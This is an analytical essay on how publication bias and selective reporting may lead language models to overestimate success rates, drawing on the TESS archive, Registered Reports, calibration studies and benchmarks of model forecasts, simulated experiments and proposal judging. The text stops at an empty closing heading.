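# Can models trained on filtered text recover calibrated base rates of success?

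## How does selective publication change the apparent rate of success?

Publication bias is the tendency for studies that found an effect to be published more often than studies that did not. Researchers have documented it in medicine and across the social sciences, and companies have a similar reason to write about the products that sold and not the ones that didn't. Large language models learn to predict text from this published record. If that record holds most of the successes and few of the failures, a model that learns it accurately may overestimate how often ideas work. To work out how large the error could be and whether it could be corrected, we first need to calculate how selective publication changes the apparent rate of success.

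The base rate of success is the share of all attempts of a stated kind, reported or not, that succeed by a stated criterion. A filtered corpus is a body of text in which an attempt's chance of appearing depends on its outcome. The filter's selection ratio measures its strength and equals the probability that a success is reported divided by the probability that a failure is reported. A ratio of 1 means that successes and failures are equally likely to be reported, even if most of both go unreported.

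Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures, even if all those probabilities are too high or too low. Someone who knows that one idea in five works, and gives every idea a 20% chance, is well calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all, while someone who ranks ideas well but makes every forecast far too high discriminates well but is poorly calibrated.

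### The odds identity

A filter's effect is easiest to see in odds, the number of successes per failure. A 20% success rate means one success for every four failures, or odds of 0.25.

Take N attempts, of which a share p succeed. Let s be the chance that a success gets reported and f the chance that a failure does. The corpus then contains N × p × s successes and N × (1 − p) × f failures. Dividing one by the other gives

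p/(1 − p) × s/f

or, in words:

**odds of success among reported attempts = odds of success among all attempts × selection ratio**

This is Bayes' rule in odds form, and it is exact as long as every report gives the outcome correctly. The number of attempts and the overall level of reporting both cancel. For example, a field that publishes 60% of successes and 6% of failures distorts its apparent success rate as much as one that publishes 10% and 1%.

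Suppose that 20% of ideas work, and that 60% of successes and 6% of failures are published. Of 1,000 ideas, 200 work and 800 fail. Readers see 120 of the successes and 48 of the failures, so 71% of the published ideas worked. Selective publication has raised the apparent odds of success from 0.25 to 2.5, a factor of ten.

Going backwards is just as easy if the ratio is known. Odds of 2.5 divided by 10 give 0.25, and the base rate of 20% comes back. But a reader who takes the ratio to be 5 will arrive at 33%, and one who takes it to be 20 will arrive at 11%. All three answers fit the corpus equally well. More text of the same kind would pin down the 71% more precisely and leave the ratio as uncertain as before. (Selection models, with which meta-analysts estimate unpublished results, get further only by adding assumptions about the results or the filter.)

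The ratio need not be the same for every kind of attempt. For attempts with features x, such as their field, cost or sponsor, the identity becomes

odds of success given x, among reported attempts = odds of success given x, among all attempts × selection ratio given x

If the ratio is 10 for every kind of idea, the filter multiplies all the odds of success by ten. A forecaster who learned from the corpus would be badly calibrated but would still rank kinds of ideas correctly, and dividing all the odds by ten would correct every forecast. If the ratio varies, the ranking can be wrong too. Suppose half the ideas of a second kind work, and 90% of the successes and 45% of the failures are published. The ratio for this kind is only 2, so its reported success rate is 67%, slightly lower than the reported rate for the ideas above, of which only one in five works. Dividing all the odds by one average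 ratio would not correct that order.

### What happened to the null results

Measuring a selection ratio directly requires a list of attempts drawn up before their outcomes were known. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), found one in the archive of TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments for researchers who win a competitive review. They traced 221 studies from 2002 to 2012 through searches and emails to the researchers, and sorted the results into strong, mixed and null based on the researchers' own descriptions. A null result is one that does not show the effect the study looked for.

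Journals published 56 of the 91 studies with strong results (62%) and 10 of the 48 with null results (21%), so the selection ratio is about 3. The odds of a strong result against a null one were 1.9 among all the studies and 5.6 among the published ones, about 3 times higher, as the identity requires. The ratio depends on what counts as failure, and it falls to 1.6 if the 82 mixed results are included. Strong results then make up 41% of all the studies and 53% of the published ones.

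Most of the loss happened before submission. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, compared with 4% of the strong ones. Among the studies that were written up, Franco and colleagues found no significant relation between the result and publication. The overall selection ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage. Strong results were about 2.7 times as likely as null results to be written up, but once written up, only about 1.1 times as likely to be published. Adding unpublished manuscripts to a corpus would therefore have recovered few of the missing null results, because most were never written up.

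Twenty-six researchers explained in detail why they had not written up their results. Fifteen gave up because they thought null results could not be published, and one of them cited "the discipline's strong preference for p < .05". Nine had moved on to other work. The other two later published support for their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

The ratio of 3 does not generalise to every field. TESS studies had passed peer review, had enough participants to detect a reasonable effect and took researchers some effort to obtain. Franco and colleagues argue that these researchers should therefore be more willing than most to publish a null result, so selection against null results is unlikely to be weaker elsewhere. That is plausible for social science, but for antidepressant trials, *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health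 research* cites publication rates of 98% for positive trials and 48% for negative ones, a ratio of about 2.

### Registered Reports and standard papers

Lists like the TESS archive are rare. Another approach is to find a part of the literature where publication doesn't depend on the results. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, describe a format that comes close. Authors submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before doing the research. If reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan.

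Scheel and colleagues (2021) checked whether the data supported the first hypothesis in each of a set of Registered Reports and standard papers in psychology. The data supported it in 96% of standard papers and 44% of Registered Reports, according to O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* gives the sample sizes as 152 standard papers and 71 Registered Reports.

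If the hypotheses in the two groups were equally likely to be supported, the identity gives a selection ratio of about 30, which is odds of 24 (96 to 4) divided by odds of 0.79 (44 to 56). Even under that assumption, the ratio is sensitive to small changes, because 4% of 152 is only about six papers. Three more negative papers would have lowered it to about 20, and three fewer would have raised it above 60.

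There are also good reasons to doubt that the hypotheses were comparable. In an earlier count from the same project, Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* found that 42 of 68 Registered Reports contained replications of previous work, while none of the standard papers did. People often replicate findings they doubt. The support rate was 54% in the original Registered Reports and 36% in the replications, though the difference could be due to chance in so small a sample. Counting only the original reports lowers the implied ratio to about 19. Chambers and Tzavella add that authors with a guarantee of publication may choose riskier hypotheses, and that the format may attract people who were careful about reporting anyway. O'Mahony points out that the journals also differed, with only three supplying both kinds of paper.

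O’Mahony tried to fix this by matching each Registered Report with two standard papers from the same journal and period, as close in topic as possible, and by counting every hypothesis. Among papers that stated hypotheses, the share of a paper's hypotheses with full or partial support averaged 78% in standard papers and 46% in Registered Reports. In *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) matched papers in sport and exercise science by journal and year, but found only ten Registered Reports. In parapsychology, *Registered reports* compares 25 papers in an early version of the format with 35 others.

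| Comparison | Positive in standard papers | Positive in Registered Reports | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, first hypothesis, unmatched (Scheel and colleagues) | 96% | 44% | about 30 |
| Psychology, health and related fields, all hypotheses, matched (O’Mahony) | 78% | 46% | about 4 |
| Sport and exercise science, all hypotheses, matched (Tsai and colleagues) | 79% | 54% | about 3 |
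| Parapsychology, all statistical tests (*Registered reports*) | 28% | 8% | about 4 |

The matched figures are more credible estimates of the format's effect, but they may be too low for psychology as a whole. Journals that offer Registered Reports may have stricter rules for all their papers, which would make their standard papers less biased than is typical of the field. The choice of figure matters because, starting from 96% support, a ratio of 30 gives a corrected rate of 44%, while a ratio of 4 gives 86%.

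None of these is purely a ratio of reporting chances, either. Registered Reports also discourage p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a publishable result) and rewriting hypotheses to fit the data. Both practices turn failures into reported successes, whereas the identity assumed that outcomes are published unchanged. Omitting outcomes from a paper has a similar effect, because the corpus can then include a study but lack most of its failures. *A manifesto for reproducible science* states that about 70% of published reports of psychology studies from TESS left out at least one measured outcome, and that the missing outcomes were much more likely to be negative. In political science, Franco and colleagues counted an average of 8.7 outcome variables in the questionnaires and 5.5 in the articles.

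### Four rates that are easy to confuse

So far, "success" has mostly meant that researchers reported support for a hypothesis. Discussions of publication bias shift between this meaning and several others, and the success rate within one field can differ widely depending on which meaning is used.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if it would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. The tests give significant results for 80% of the true hypotheses and 5% of the false ones, which makes 80 true positives and 45 false positives. Suppose also that journals publish 60% of the significant results and 6% of the others, and that someone repeats every published positive study with the same chances of error.

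| Rate | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed (the hypothesis is true) | 10% |
| Tests that reach significance | 12.5% |
| Published positive claims that are true | 64% |
| Published positive claims that replicate | 53% |

Of the papers printed in journals, 59% report a positive result. If journals printed everything, that figure would drop to 12.5%, while the 64% and the 53% would not change, because filtering on significance alone removes true and false positives in equal proportion. A replication rate therefore does not show how many null results went unpublished, and cannot substitute for the base rate.

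Real data show the same spread. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues estimated in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* that 89.6% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were significant. When they repeated positive claims from 164 papers, 49.3% of the papers replicated by the usual test of a significant result in the same direction. Across thirteen definitions of a successful replication, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Neither the 89.6% nor the 49.3% measures how many of the hypotheses that social scientists test are true.

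In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) runs into this problem when applying the idea of publication bias to "AI scientist" systems, which search the literature, propose hypotheses and test them with little human help. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology the estimate is 92% minus 36%, or 0.56. Both shares cover only published hypotheses, but Chauhan treats the gap as measuring how far the literature overstates success relative to all the hypotheses under consideration.

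But both terms describe published work, so the gap would be 0.56 whether psychologists had abandoned ten other attempts or ten thousand. The gap can even be zero under a severe filter. In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, 71% of the reported ideas appear to have worked and 71% did work, although the base rate is 20%. Chauhan has estimated how far published claims exceed their replication record. A model that relies on the literature may well inherit that error, but it is an error about which published claims to believe. Estimating the success rate of attempts also requires the selection ratio.

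Chauhan argues that an AI scientist would amplify the gap by factors of 1.4 when it retrieves papers, 1.3 when it writes and 1.2 when it evaluates the result, for a combined factor of 2.18. These factors are assumptions that Chauhan chose in light of related findings, including the 40-point difference in publication rates in the TESS data. Chauhan calls them "first-order estimates", and they are not based on measurements of a working system. Applied to psychology, they increase the gap from 0.56 to 1.22. A difference between two proportions cannot exceed 1, and Chauhan says to read the figure as an index. Odds would be better for correcting a forecast, because multiplying them by any positive ratio still gives a probability between 0 and 1.

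## What does a language model learn about success from filtered text?

In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, 20% of the ideas work, but 71% of the published ones do. A language model trained on the publications might give a new idea a 71% chance of working, a 20% chance or something in between. Its estimate depends on what else the corpus contains and on post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

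### Corpus frequency and stated probability

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next word of a huge body of text. It gives every possible word a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that every report on an idea ends with "worked" or "failed", and that nothing earlier in the report helps to predict which. If 71% of the reports end with "worked" and the model gives that word probability q, its average loss is

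−0.71 ln q − 0.29 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.60, when q = 0.71. A model that gave "worked" a probability of 20%, the true base rate, would have a loss of 1.21, so training would push it towards the corpus rate.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also describe pretraining as estimating a probability distribution over text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why calibration tends to follow. If a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, and they argue that such easy improvements rarely remain after pretraining. They measured a model's confidence by sampling many answers to each question and taking the share that agreed with the most common answer. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were reliably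 well calibrated when they answered directly.

That calibration is relative to the training text, though, which for success rates covers only the reported attempts.

The loss calculation also applies only to predictions made inside a report of finished work. For a question about whether an untested idea will work, the relevant text is where people put numbers on such chances, for example in grant reviews, investment memos and articles on how many start-ups fail. A model could give "worked" a 71% probability at the end of an abstract and answer "20%" to a direct question, and both predictions could match its corpus. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the link to corpus frequencies weakens further. Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning broke calibration even in base models.

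### Copying the rate or discounting it

The corpus also contains evidence about its own filter, including failure statistics, debates about replication and studies of publication bias such as the one on the TESS archive. A model could in principle use this evidence to discount the success rate in published reports. If it divides the corpus odds of 2.5 by some factor d, the possibilities look like this:

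| Behaviour | d | Stated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the corpus rate | 1 | 71% |
| Discounts it in part | 3 | 45% |
| Discounts it fully | 10 | 20% |
| Discounts it too much | 20 | 11% |

To discount fully, a model needs the right selection ratio for the kind of attempt being judged, and the literature rarely provides one. A model that applied the TESS ratio of about 3 here would discount only partly. It would also have to apply what it learned about publication bias to a question that doesn't mention the bias.

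Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, tested what happens when general statements in the training data conflict with the pattern of the examples. They fine-tuned (further trained) models on short profiles of teachers. In some runs, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. They then added statements that almost all teachers in a country missing from the profiles were of one sex. Where the statements conflicted with the profiles, a model that followed only the profiles would put the chance that a teacher from that country was of the stated sex at 20%, and one that followed the statements would put it at about 90%.

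The models' results fell in between. On average, the statements shifted the log odds by 0.52 in the largest version of GPT-3, which would raise a 20% chance to 30%, and by 1.46 in the smaller Llama-2 7B, which would raise it to 52%. Within the GPT-3 family, size made surprisingly little difference from 0.4 billion to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

Partial discounting predicts this pattern, but the analogy is loose. These models answered without reasoning first, whereas a current model can write out that published results are a selected sample before giving a number. However, a model told about publication bias still has to work out the correction, while the statements about teachers gave the answer directly.

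### Earlier work on reporting bias

Researchers studied a similar problem before large language models existed. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text and compared the counts with how often the events described actually happen. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

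Those counts would imply a selection ratio of about 6 if each race had two runners, and about 57 if each had ten. Both figures are rough because the counts are of mentions, and one famous win can produce thousands of them.

But the bias can also favour failure. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time", and plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, which are far more common per mile travelled. People write about what is unusual or important to them, which tends to favour successes where success is rare, as with start-ups or new drugs, and failures where success is routine, as with flights. A model that copied its corpus would be too optimistic about start-ups and too pessimistic about flights, and lowering all its forecasts of success would make it even more pessimistic about flights.

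Early neural models copied the frequencies found in text and sometimes exaggerated them. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave better estimates than phrase counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating. But for rare events such as dying, the models' estimates were even higher than the corpus frequency. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people how often 521 common objects appear in each of eleven colours. Books mention green bananas far more often than yellow ones, presumably because writers seldom state a colour that readers already expect. The models' colour predictions had an average correlation of 0.63 with phrase counts and only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgments.

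*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the colour test with much larger models. For objects with one typical colour, phrase counts give the right colour 44% of the time. After five worked examples, the largest PaLM model was right 81% of the time and the largest GPT-3 model 82%. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its predictions moved closer to people's judgments and slightly further from the phrase counts.

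So a model can learn from text that the most frequent phrase doesn't describe the usual case, but it is less clear that this carries over to success rates. Liu and colleagues point out that longer passages may state an object's typical colour, or that the models may have learned what "most" implies. A large corpus will include the statement that bananas are yellow. For many kinds of attempt, though, nobody has written down the base rate, because nobody knows it, and a larger model can't recover it from the successes alone. A forecast also needs the actual proportion, whereas choosing the right colour only requires knowing which one is most common.

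Models of that period were worse at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones than possible events from impossible ones. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested whether five models gave a higher probability to the more plausible of two sentences. The models succeeded on 93% to 98% of pairs in which the alternative was mostly impossible, such as a laptop buying a teacher. When the alternative was merely unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, they succeeded on only 74% to 84% of pairs, while people succeeded on 95%. Larger models did better on these pairs, but even one with 30 billion parameters didn't close the gap. Nearly all questions about whether an idea will work involve unlikely outcomes rather than impossible ones.

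These are older results from models much weaker than today's. They suggest that straightforward copying is less likely for facts that the text states somewhere, but they don't show what happens when the text omits most of the failures.

### Post-training as a rival cause

A chat model may be too optimistic for reasons other than its corpus. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-training with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration of base models. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence on a multiple-choice exam after instruction tuning (training on example requests and responses), whichever dataset the developers used. Kalai and colleagues blame incentives in part, because most benchmarks reward confident guessing by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

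Overconfidence is different from optimism, since a model can be overconfident that an idea will fail. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure the direction of the error. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a neighbourhood clothing shop that is considering selling online. They asked models for the chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%, and the benchmark's score, called Skew, is the amount by which they exceed it:

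Skew = chance of success + chance of failure − 100

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. By this definition, 14 of 16 models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 to +16.6. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic.

Those labels are misleading, because Skew measures how far a model overstates whichever outcome the question names, and swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged. A model that puts the chance of success at 30% and the chance of failure at 80% has a Skew of +10 and counts as optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a Skew of −15 and counts as pessimistic.

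They also published the average answers of six models from a smaller run. The last column below averages the direct estimate of success with 100 minus the estimated chance of failure.

| Model | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew | Success rate implied by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
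| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models gave failure a higher average chance than success. The implied success rates are all close to 50%, and the rate for the "pessimistic" Sonnet is about the same as for the "optimistic" Haiku. The invented scenarios have no true outcomes, so no one can tell whether 47% or 51% is too high. The benchmark tests internal consistency, so a model that gave every idea a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would get a perfect score of zero. Measuring optimism about real attempts requires scoring forecasts against real outcomes.

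The benchmark is more informative about post-training. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with the chat versions built from them. Post-training lowered Skew in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Skew rose by 53.5 points in a small Gemma model and fell by 2.8 in a Mistral model, although only 11% of the Mistral base model's responses were usable. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more.

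For Skew to change by 40 points, at least one of the two average answers has to move by 20 or more. The pairs show that post-training can change stated probabilities enough to hide or imitate an effect of the corpus, but not whether forecasts of success became too high. The base models also differed in direction, with six having a positive Skew and five a negative one.

When a scenario stated the base rate, the bias disappeared. On 15 such items, including one about a venture capital firm that invests in 10% of applicants, every model repeated the stated rate and the average offset was 0.00. This suggests that supplying the right base rate could help, but the task was close to reading comprehension. The models didn't have to adjust the rate for the merits of a particular idea, and they would presumably have repeated a rate taken from a filtered corpus too.

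Warning a model about optimism helped less. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they describe as removing only about a third of its Skew of +10.0. That fraction is uncertain because it compares a change in an average estimate with a score based on the sum of two estimates. If the warning had lowered the model's estimate for success and raised its estimate for failure by the same amount, Skew would not have changed.

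### Separating the corpus from post-training

A base model and its chat version share a corpus, so comparing their forecasts on attempts with known outcomes would isolate what post-training changed. However, base models often fail to answer in the requested form. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, so they did not separate the effect of the training from the effect of the format. Researchers should therefore ask both versions the same questions with and without the chat format. They should also vary the wording, since *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to rephrasing than the base version.

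An error that remains in the base model could come from the filter or from something else, such as a habit of answering near 50%. Comparing kinds of attempt with different selection ratios would help to tell these apart. For each kind, researchers could fit

ln(stated odds) − ln(true odds) = a + b × ln(selection ratio)

Here b is 1 if the model copies the corpus rate, 0 if it fully corrects for the filter, and in between if it partly corrects. The constant a captures any optimism or pessimism that applies equally to every kind of attempt, including a general shift from post-training. Fitting the equation separately to the base and chat versions would show whether post-training changed a, b or both.

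The two kinds of idea from the previous section show why this works. A model that copies the corpus would rank the kind that works 20% of the time slightly above the kind that works 50% of the time, while a model that fully discounts for the filtering would rank it far below. Adding the same amount of optimism to every forecast wouldn't change either ranking. Attempts whose failures get more coverage than their successes, such as flights, provide another check. Copying would make a model too pessimistic about them, while general optimism would make it too optimistic.

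The equation requires true success rates and selection ratios for many kinds of attempt, but few fields have measured either. These kinds of attempt should also have similar base rates. Otherwise, if the filter is strongest where success is rarest, a model that just answers near 50% will appear to have copied its rates from the corpus. A cleaner test would be to train otherwise identical models on complete and deliberately filtered versions of the same records.

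## Do current models overestimate how often ideas work?

Even without models trained on deliberately filtered records, researchers can compare existing models' predictions with the results of real studies. In most of these comparisons, models lean towards "yes". They overestimate the size of experimental effects, approve weak research proposals and rarely predict that nothing will happen. But this bias can have causes other than failures missing from the training data. Few of the comparisons measure a base rate of success, because that requires a test set containing all attempts of some kind, or a random sample of them, and researchers usually chose their test cases in other ways.

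### Simulated participants

Some social scientists now run experiments on language models before, or instead of, running them on people. They describe a person to the model, show it the text that a real participant would see, and ask how that person would respond. They repeat this for many imagined people, with and without the treatment, to predict the treatment's effect.

In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the US. The experiments measured 469 effects in 119,330 participants, and all were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. Memory of the results is unlikely to explain this,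 because the correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended. In a second archive of 15 very large studies, with 606 effects, the correlation was lower but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects by a factor of about two, according to a commentary by Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology. So the model was good at telling stronger treatments from weaker ones but poorly calibrated on the size of their effects, which is what a filter of constant strength would produce.

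Publication bias could cause an error of this size. Suppose a treatment's true effect is 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and researchers test it by comparing two groups of 50 people. A positive result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is at least 0.39, about twice the true effect. A model that learned effect sizes from such significant results would overestimate the effect of a new treatment.

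Simulations also make mistakes about whether there is an effect at all. Cui and colleagues (2025) had models simulate 156 randomly selected experiments from psychology and management. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. These maximums may come from different models. If a single model had both rates, a researcher using it to screen new ideas would see roughly 80% of them succeed in simulation, whether the true share was 20% or 80%.

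### When simulated people vary too little

A model could make both errors even if it had learned nothing from a filtered corpus. A standardized effect is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, so it grows if the averages move further apart or if individual answers vary less.

Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people's answers have an SD of 20 points. The standardized effect is 2/20, or 0.10, which isn't significant with 500 people in each group (p = 0.11). Suppose a model predicts the same 2-point rise, but its simulated answers have an SD of only 14 points. The standardized effect becomes 0.14, which is significant with the same group sizes (p = 0.02). The model predicted the average change perfectly, but because its simulated answers vary less, it appears to have exaggerated the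 effect and turned a null result into a positive one.

Simulated people vary too little, at least in some models. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 US adults who had completed two-hour interviews, surveys and five published experiments. The 2026 version used Claude Opus 5.5. When the model received only demographic details, the standard deviation of the simulated survey answers was 0.70 of the human figure, and the median experimental effect was 8.2 times too large. Adding the interviews and survey answers raised the standard deviation to 0.87 of the human figure and reduced the inflation to 4.9 times.

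But a simulated SD that is 0.70 of the human one inflates standardized effects by a factor of only about 1.4 (1/0.70). To account for the whole factor of 8.2, the simulated SD would have to be 0.12 of the human one. Park and colleagues measured the 0.70 on the survey, and answers to the experiments may have been more uniform. If they weren't, most of the inflation must have come from simulated averages that differed too much between conditions.

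One of the five experiments had a null result in people, with an effect of 0.04 SD (p = 0.52), but the demographic simulations gave a significant effect of 0.23. Dividing 0.04 by 0.70 to allow for low variance gives only 0.06, and an effect needs to be about 0.12 to reach significance in a sample of this size, so low variance of that degree would not have made the effect significant. The simulations with both interviews and surveys correctly gave no significant effect. Those with surveys alone gave a significant effect in the opposite direction, which doesn't look like optimism.

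Simulated averages move too far, possibly because the model learned inflated effects from published studies. Alternatively, the treatment may dominate a prompt that contains little else, in which case adding a long interview would dilute its influence. The drop from 8.2 to 4.9 fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

Low variance doesn't explain every case either. Park and colleagues found little sign of it in demographic simulations with the older GPT-4o, and it may not explain the doubling that Ashokkumar and colleagues found with GPT-4. Comparing the raw differences between groups, before dividing by any SD, would show how much low variance contributes in each case.

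The inflation also varies widely between models. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which came with an AI-generated credibility label. They measured the label's effect by partial η², roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the label explains once other factors are set aside. The share was about 0.3% in people, 0.2% in GPT-5.2 and 0.1% in Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), but 16.8% in Llama 3.2 (3 billion). These models presumably learned from much of the same published science, so the filter on what gets published can't alone explain why only one of them exaggerated the effect. This was a single experiment, though, and the label's effect in people was very small.

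### Judging research proposals

A funder, or an AI agent that runs its own experiments, has to judge proposals before there are any results. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *SoundnessBench*, using papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. From 35,209 submissions between 2022 and 2026, they kept 1,099 on which the reviewers were confident and largely agreed, leaving out papers with middling soundness scores. The 641 papers with high scores counted as sound and the 458 with low scores as unsound. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, without the results.

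Twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled every proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt requested a structured assessment, and the strict one instructed the model to assume low soundness unless the idea and the design were clearly strong. The last two columns below are calculated from the averages Ho and colleagues report.

| Prompt | Sound proposals passed | Unsound proposals passed | Gap | All proposals passed |
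|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 18 points | 84% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16 points | 29% |

Reviewers had rated 58% of these proposals sound, so the models passed far too many under the standard prompt and far too few under the strict one. The gap between the pass rates for sound and unsound proposals barely changed, so on average the strict prompt did not make the models better at telling good proposals from bad ones.

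Models reacted very differently to the strict prompt. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model under the standard prompt, rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 improved, with its gap widening from 25 to 39 points. A warning that corrects one model can therefore make another useless, so anyone using such a warning needs to test it on their chosen model.

The 74.0% figure doesn't show that the models overestimated the share of sound proposals. A model that gave every proposal a 58% chance of being sound would have the base rate exactly right. But if it had to choose one of two labels, it would call every proposal sound and so pass 100% of the unsound ones. Measuring a model's estimate of the base rate requires asking it for probabilities.

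The labels are also based on reviewers' opinions rather than outcomes. The reviewers had read the full papers, and strong results may have made a design look sounder than it was. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Models passed 64.8% of the proposals that these experts called unsound, and a similar 65.3% of those labeled unsound from the reviews. But the published scores imply that the experts considered only about 26% of the 327 sound, compared with 36% under the reviewers' labels, so the correct base rate depends on who judges the proposals. A sound design also doesn't mean that the idea will work, since a good experiment can show that a hypothesis is false.

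A filtered corpus may have contributed to the models' leniency. Most published papers present their designs as adequate, so a model reads few examples of plans marked as flawed. However, this explanation fits ICLR less well, because its submissions and reviews are public, including the unfavourable ones. Post-training may also have contributed, but the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B behaved similarly under the standard prompt. The models may also miss subtle flaws. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, so it can reject a proposal when the problem is obvious.

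### Predicting no effect

Models also predict the absence of an effect less often than researchers do. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the research question and the authors' hypotheses from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then gave 26 models each question with its context and asked for hypotheses. The authors had proposed a null hypothesis, meaning here a prediction of no effect, relationship or difference, in 0.8% of the papers. Every model proposed null hypotheses much less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the authors had proposed one, none of the 26 models did.

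Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias in the training data as one possible cause. They also considered post-training, which can make models too agreeable, but base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than instruction-tuned ones.

The link to unpublished results is indirect, because a null result is different from a null hypothesis. Most researchers whose studies find nothing had predicted an effect. If journals published all of those studies, the corpus would gain many null results but perhaps very few null hypotheses. Another, simpler explanation is that a model that proposes the most likely kind of hypothesis will almost never produce a kind that appears in 0.8% of papers, even if it has learned that frequency perfectly. Proposing an effect also doesn't reveal what probability the model assigns to it.

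The same study gives more evidence that models rate ideas leniently. Scientists supplied 25,139 sets of ratings, scoring hypotheses on nine-point scales for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Models' scores on the same scales clustered a little above the middle, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any scale. Again, no one knows which of these hypotheses are true, so the comparison is between two sets of opinions.

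### Forecasting results

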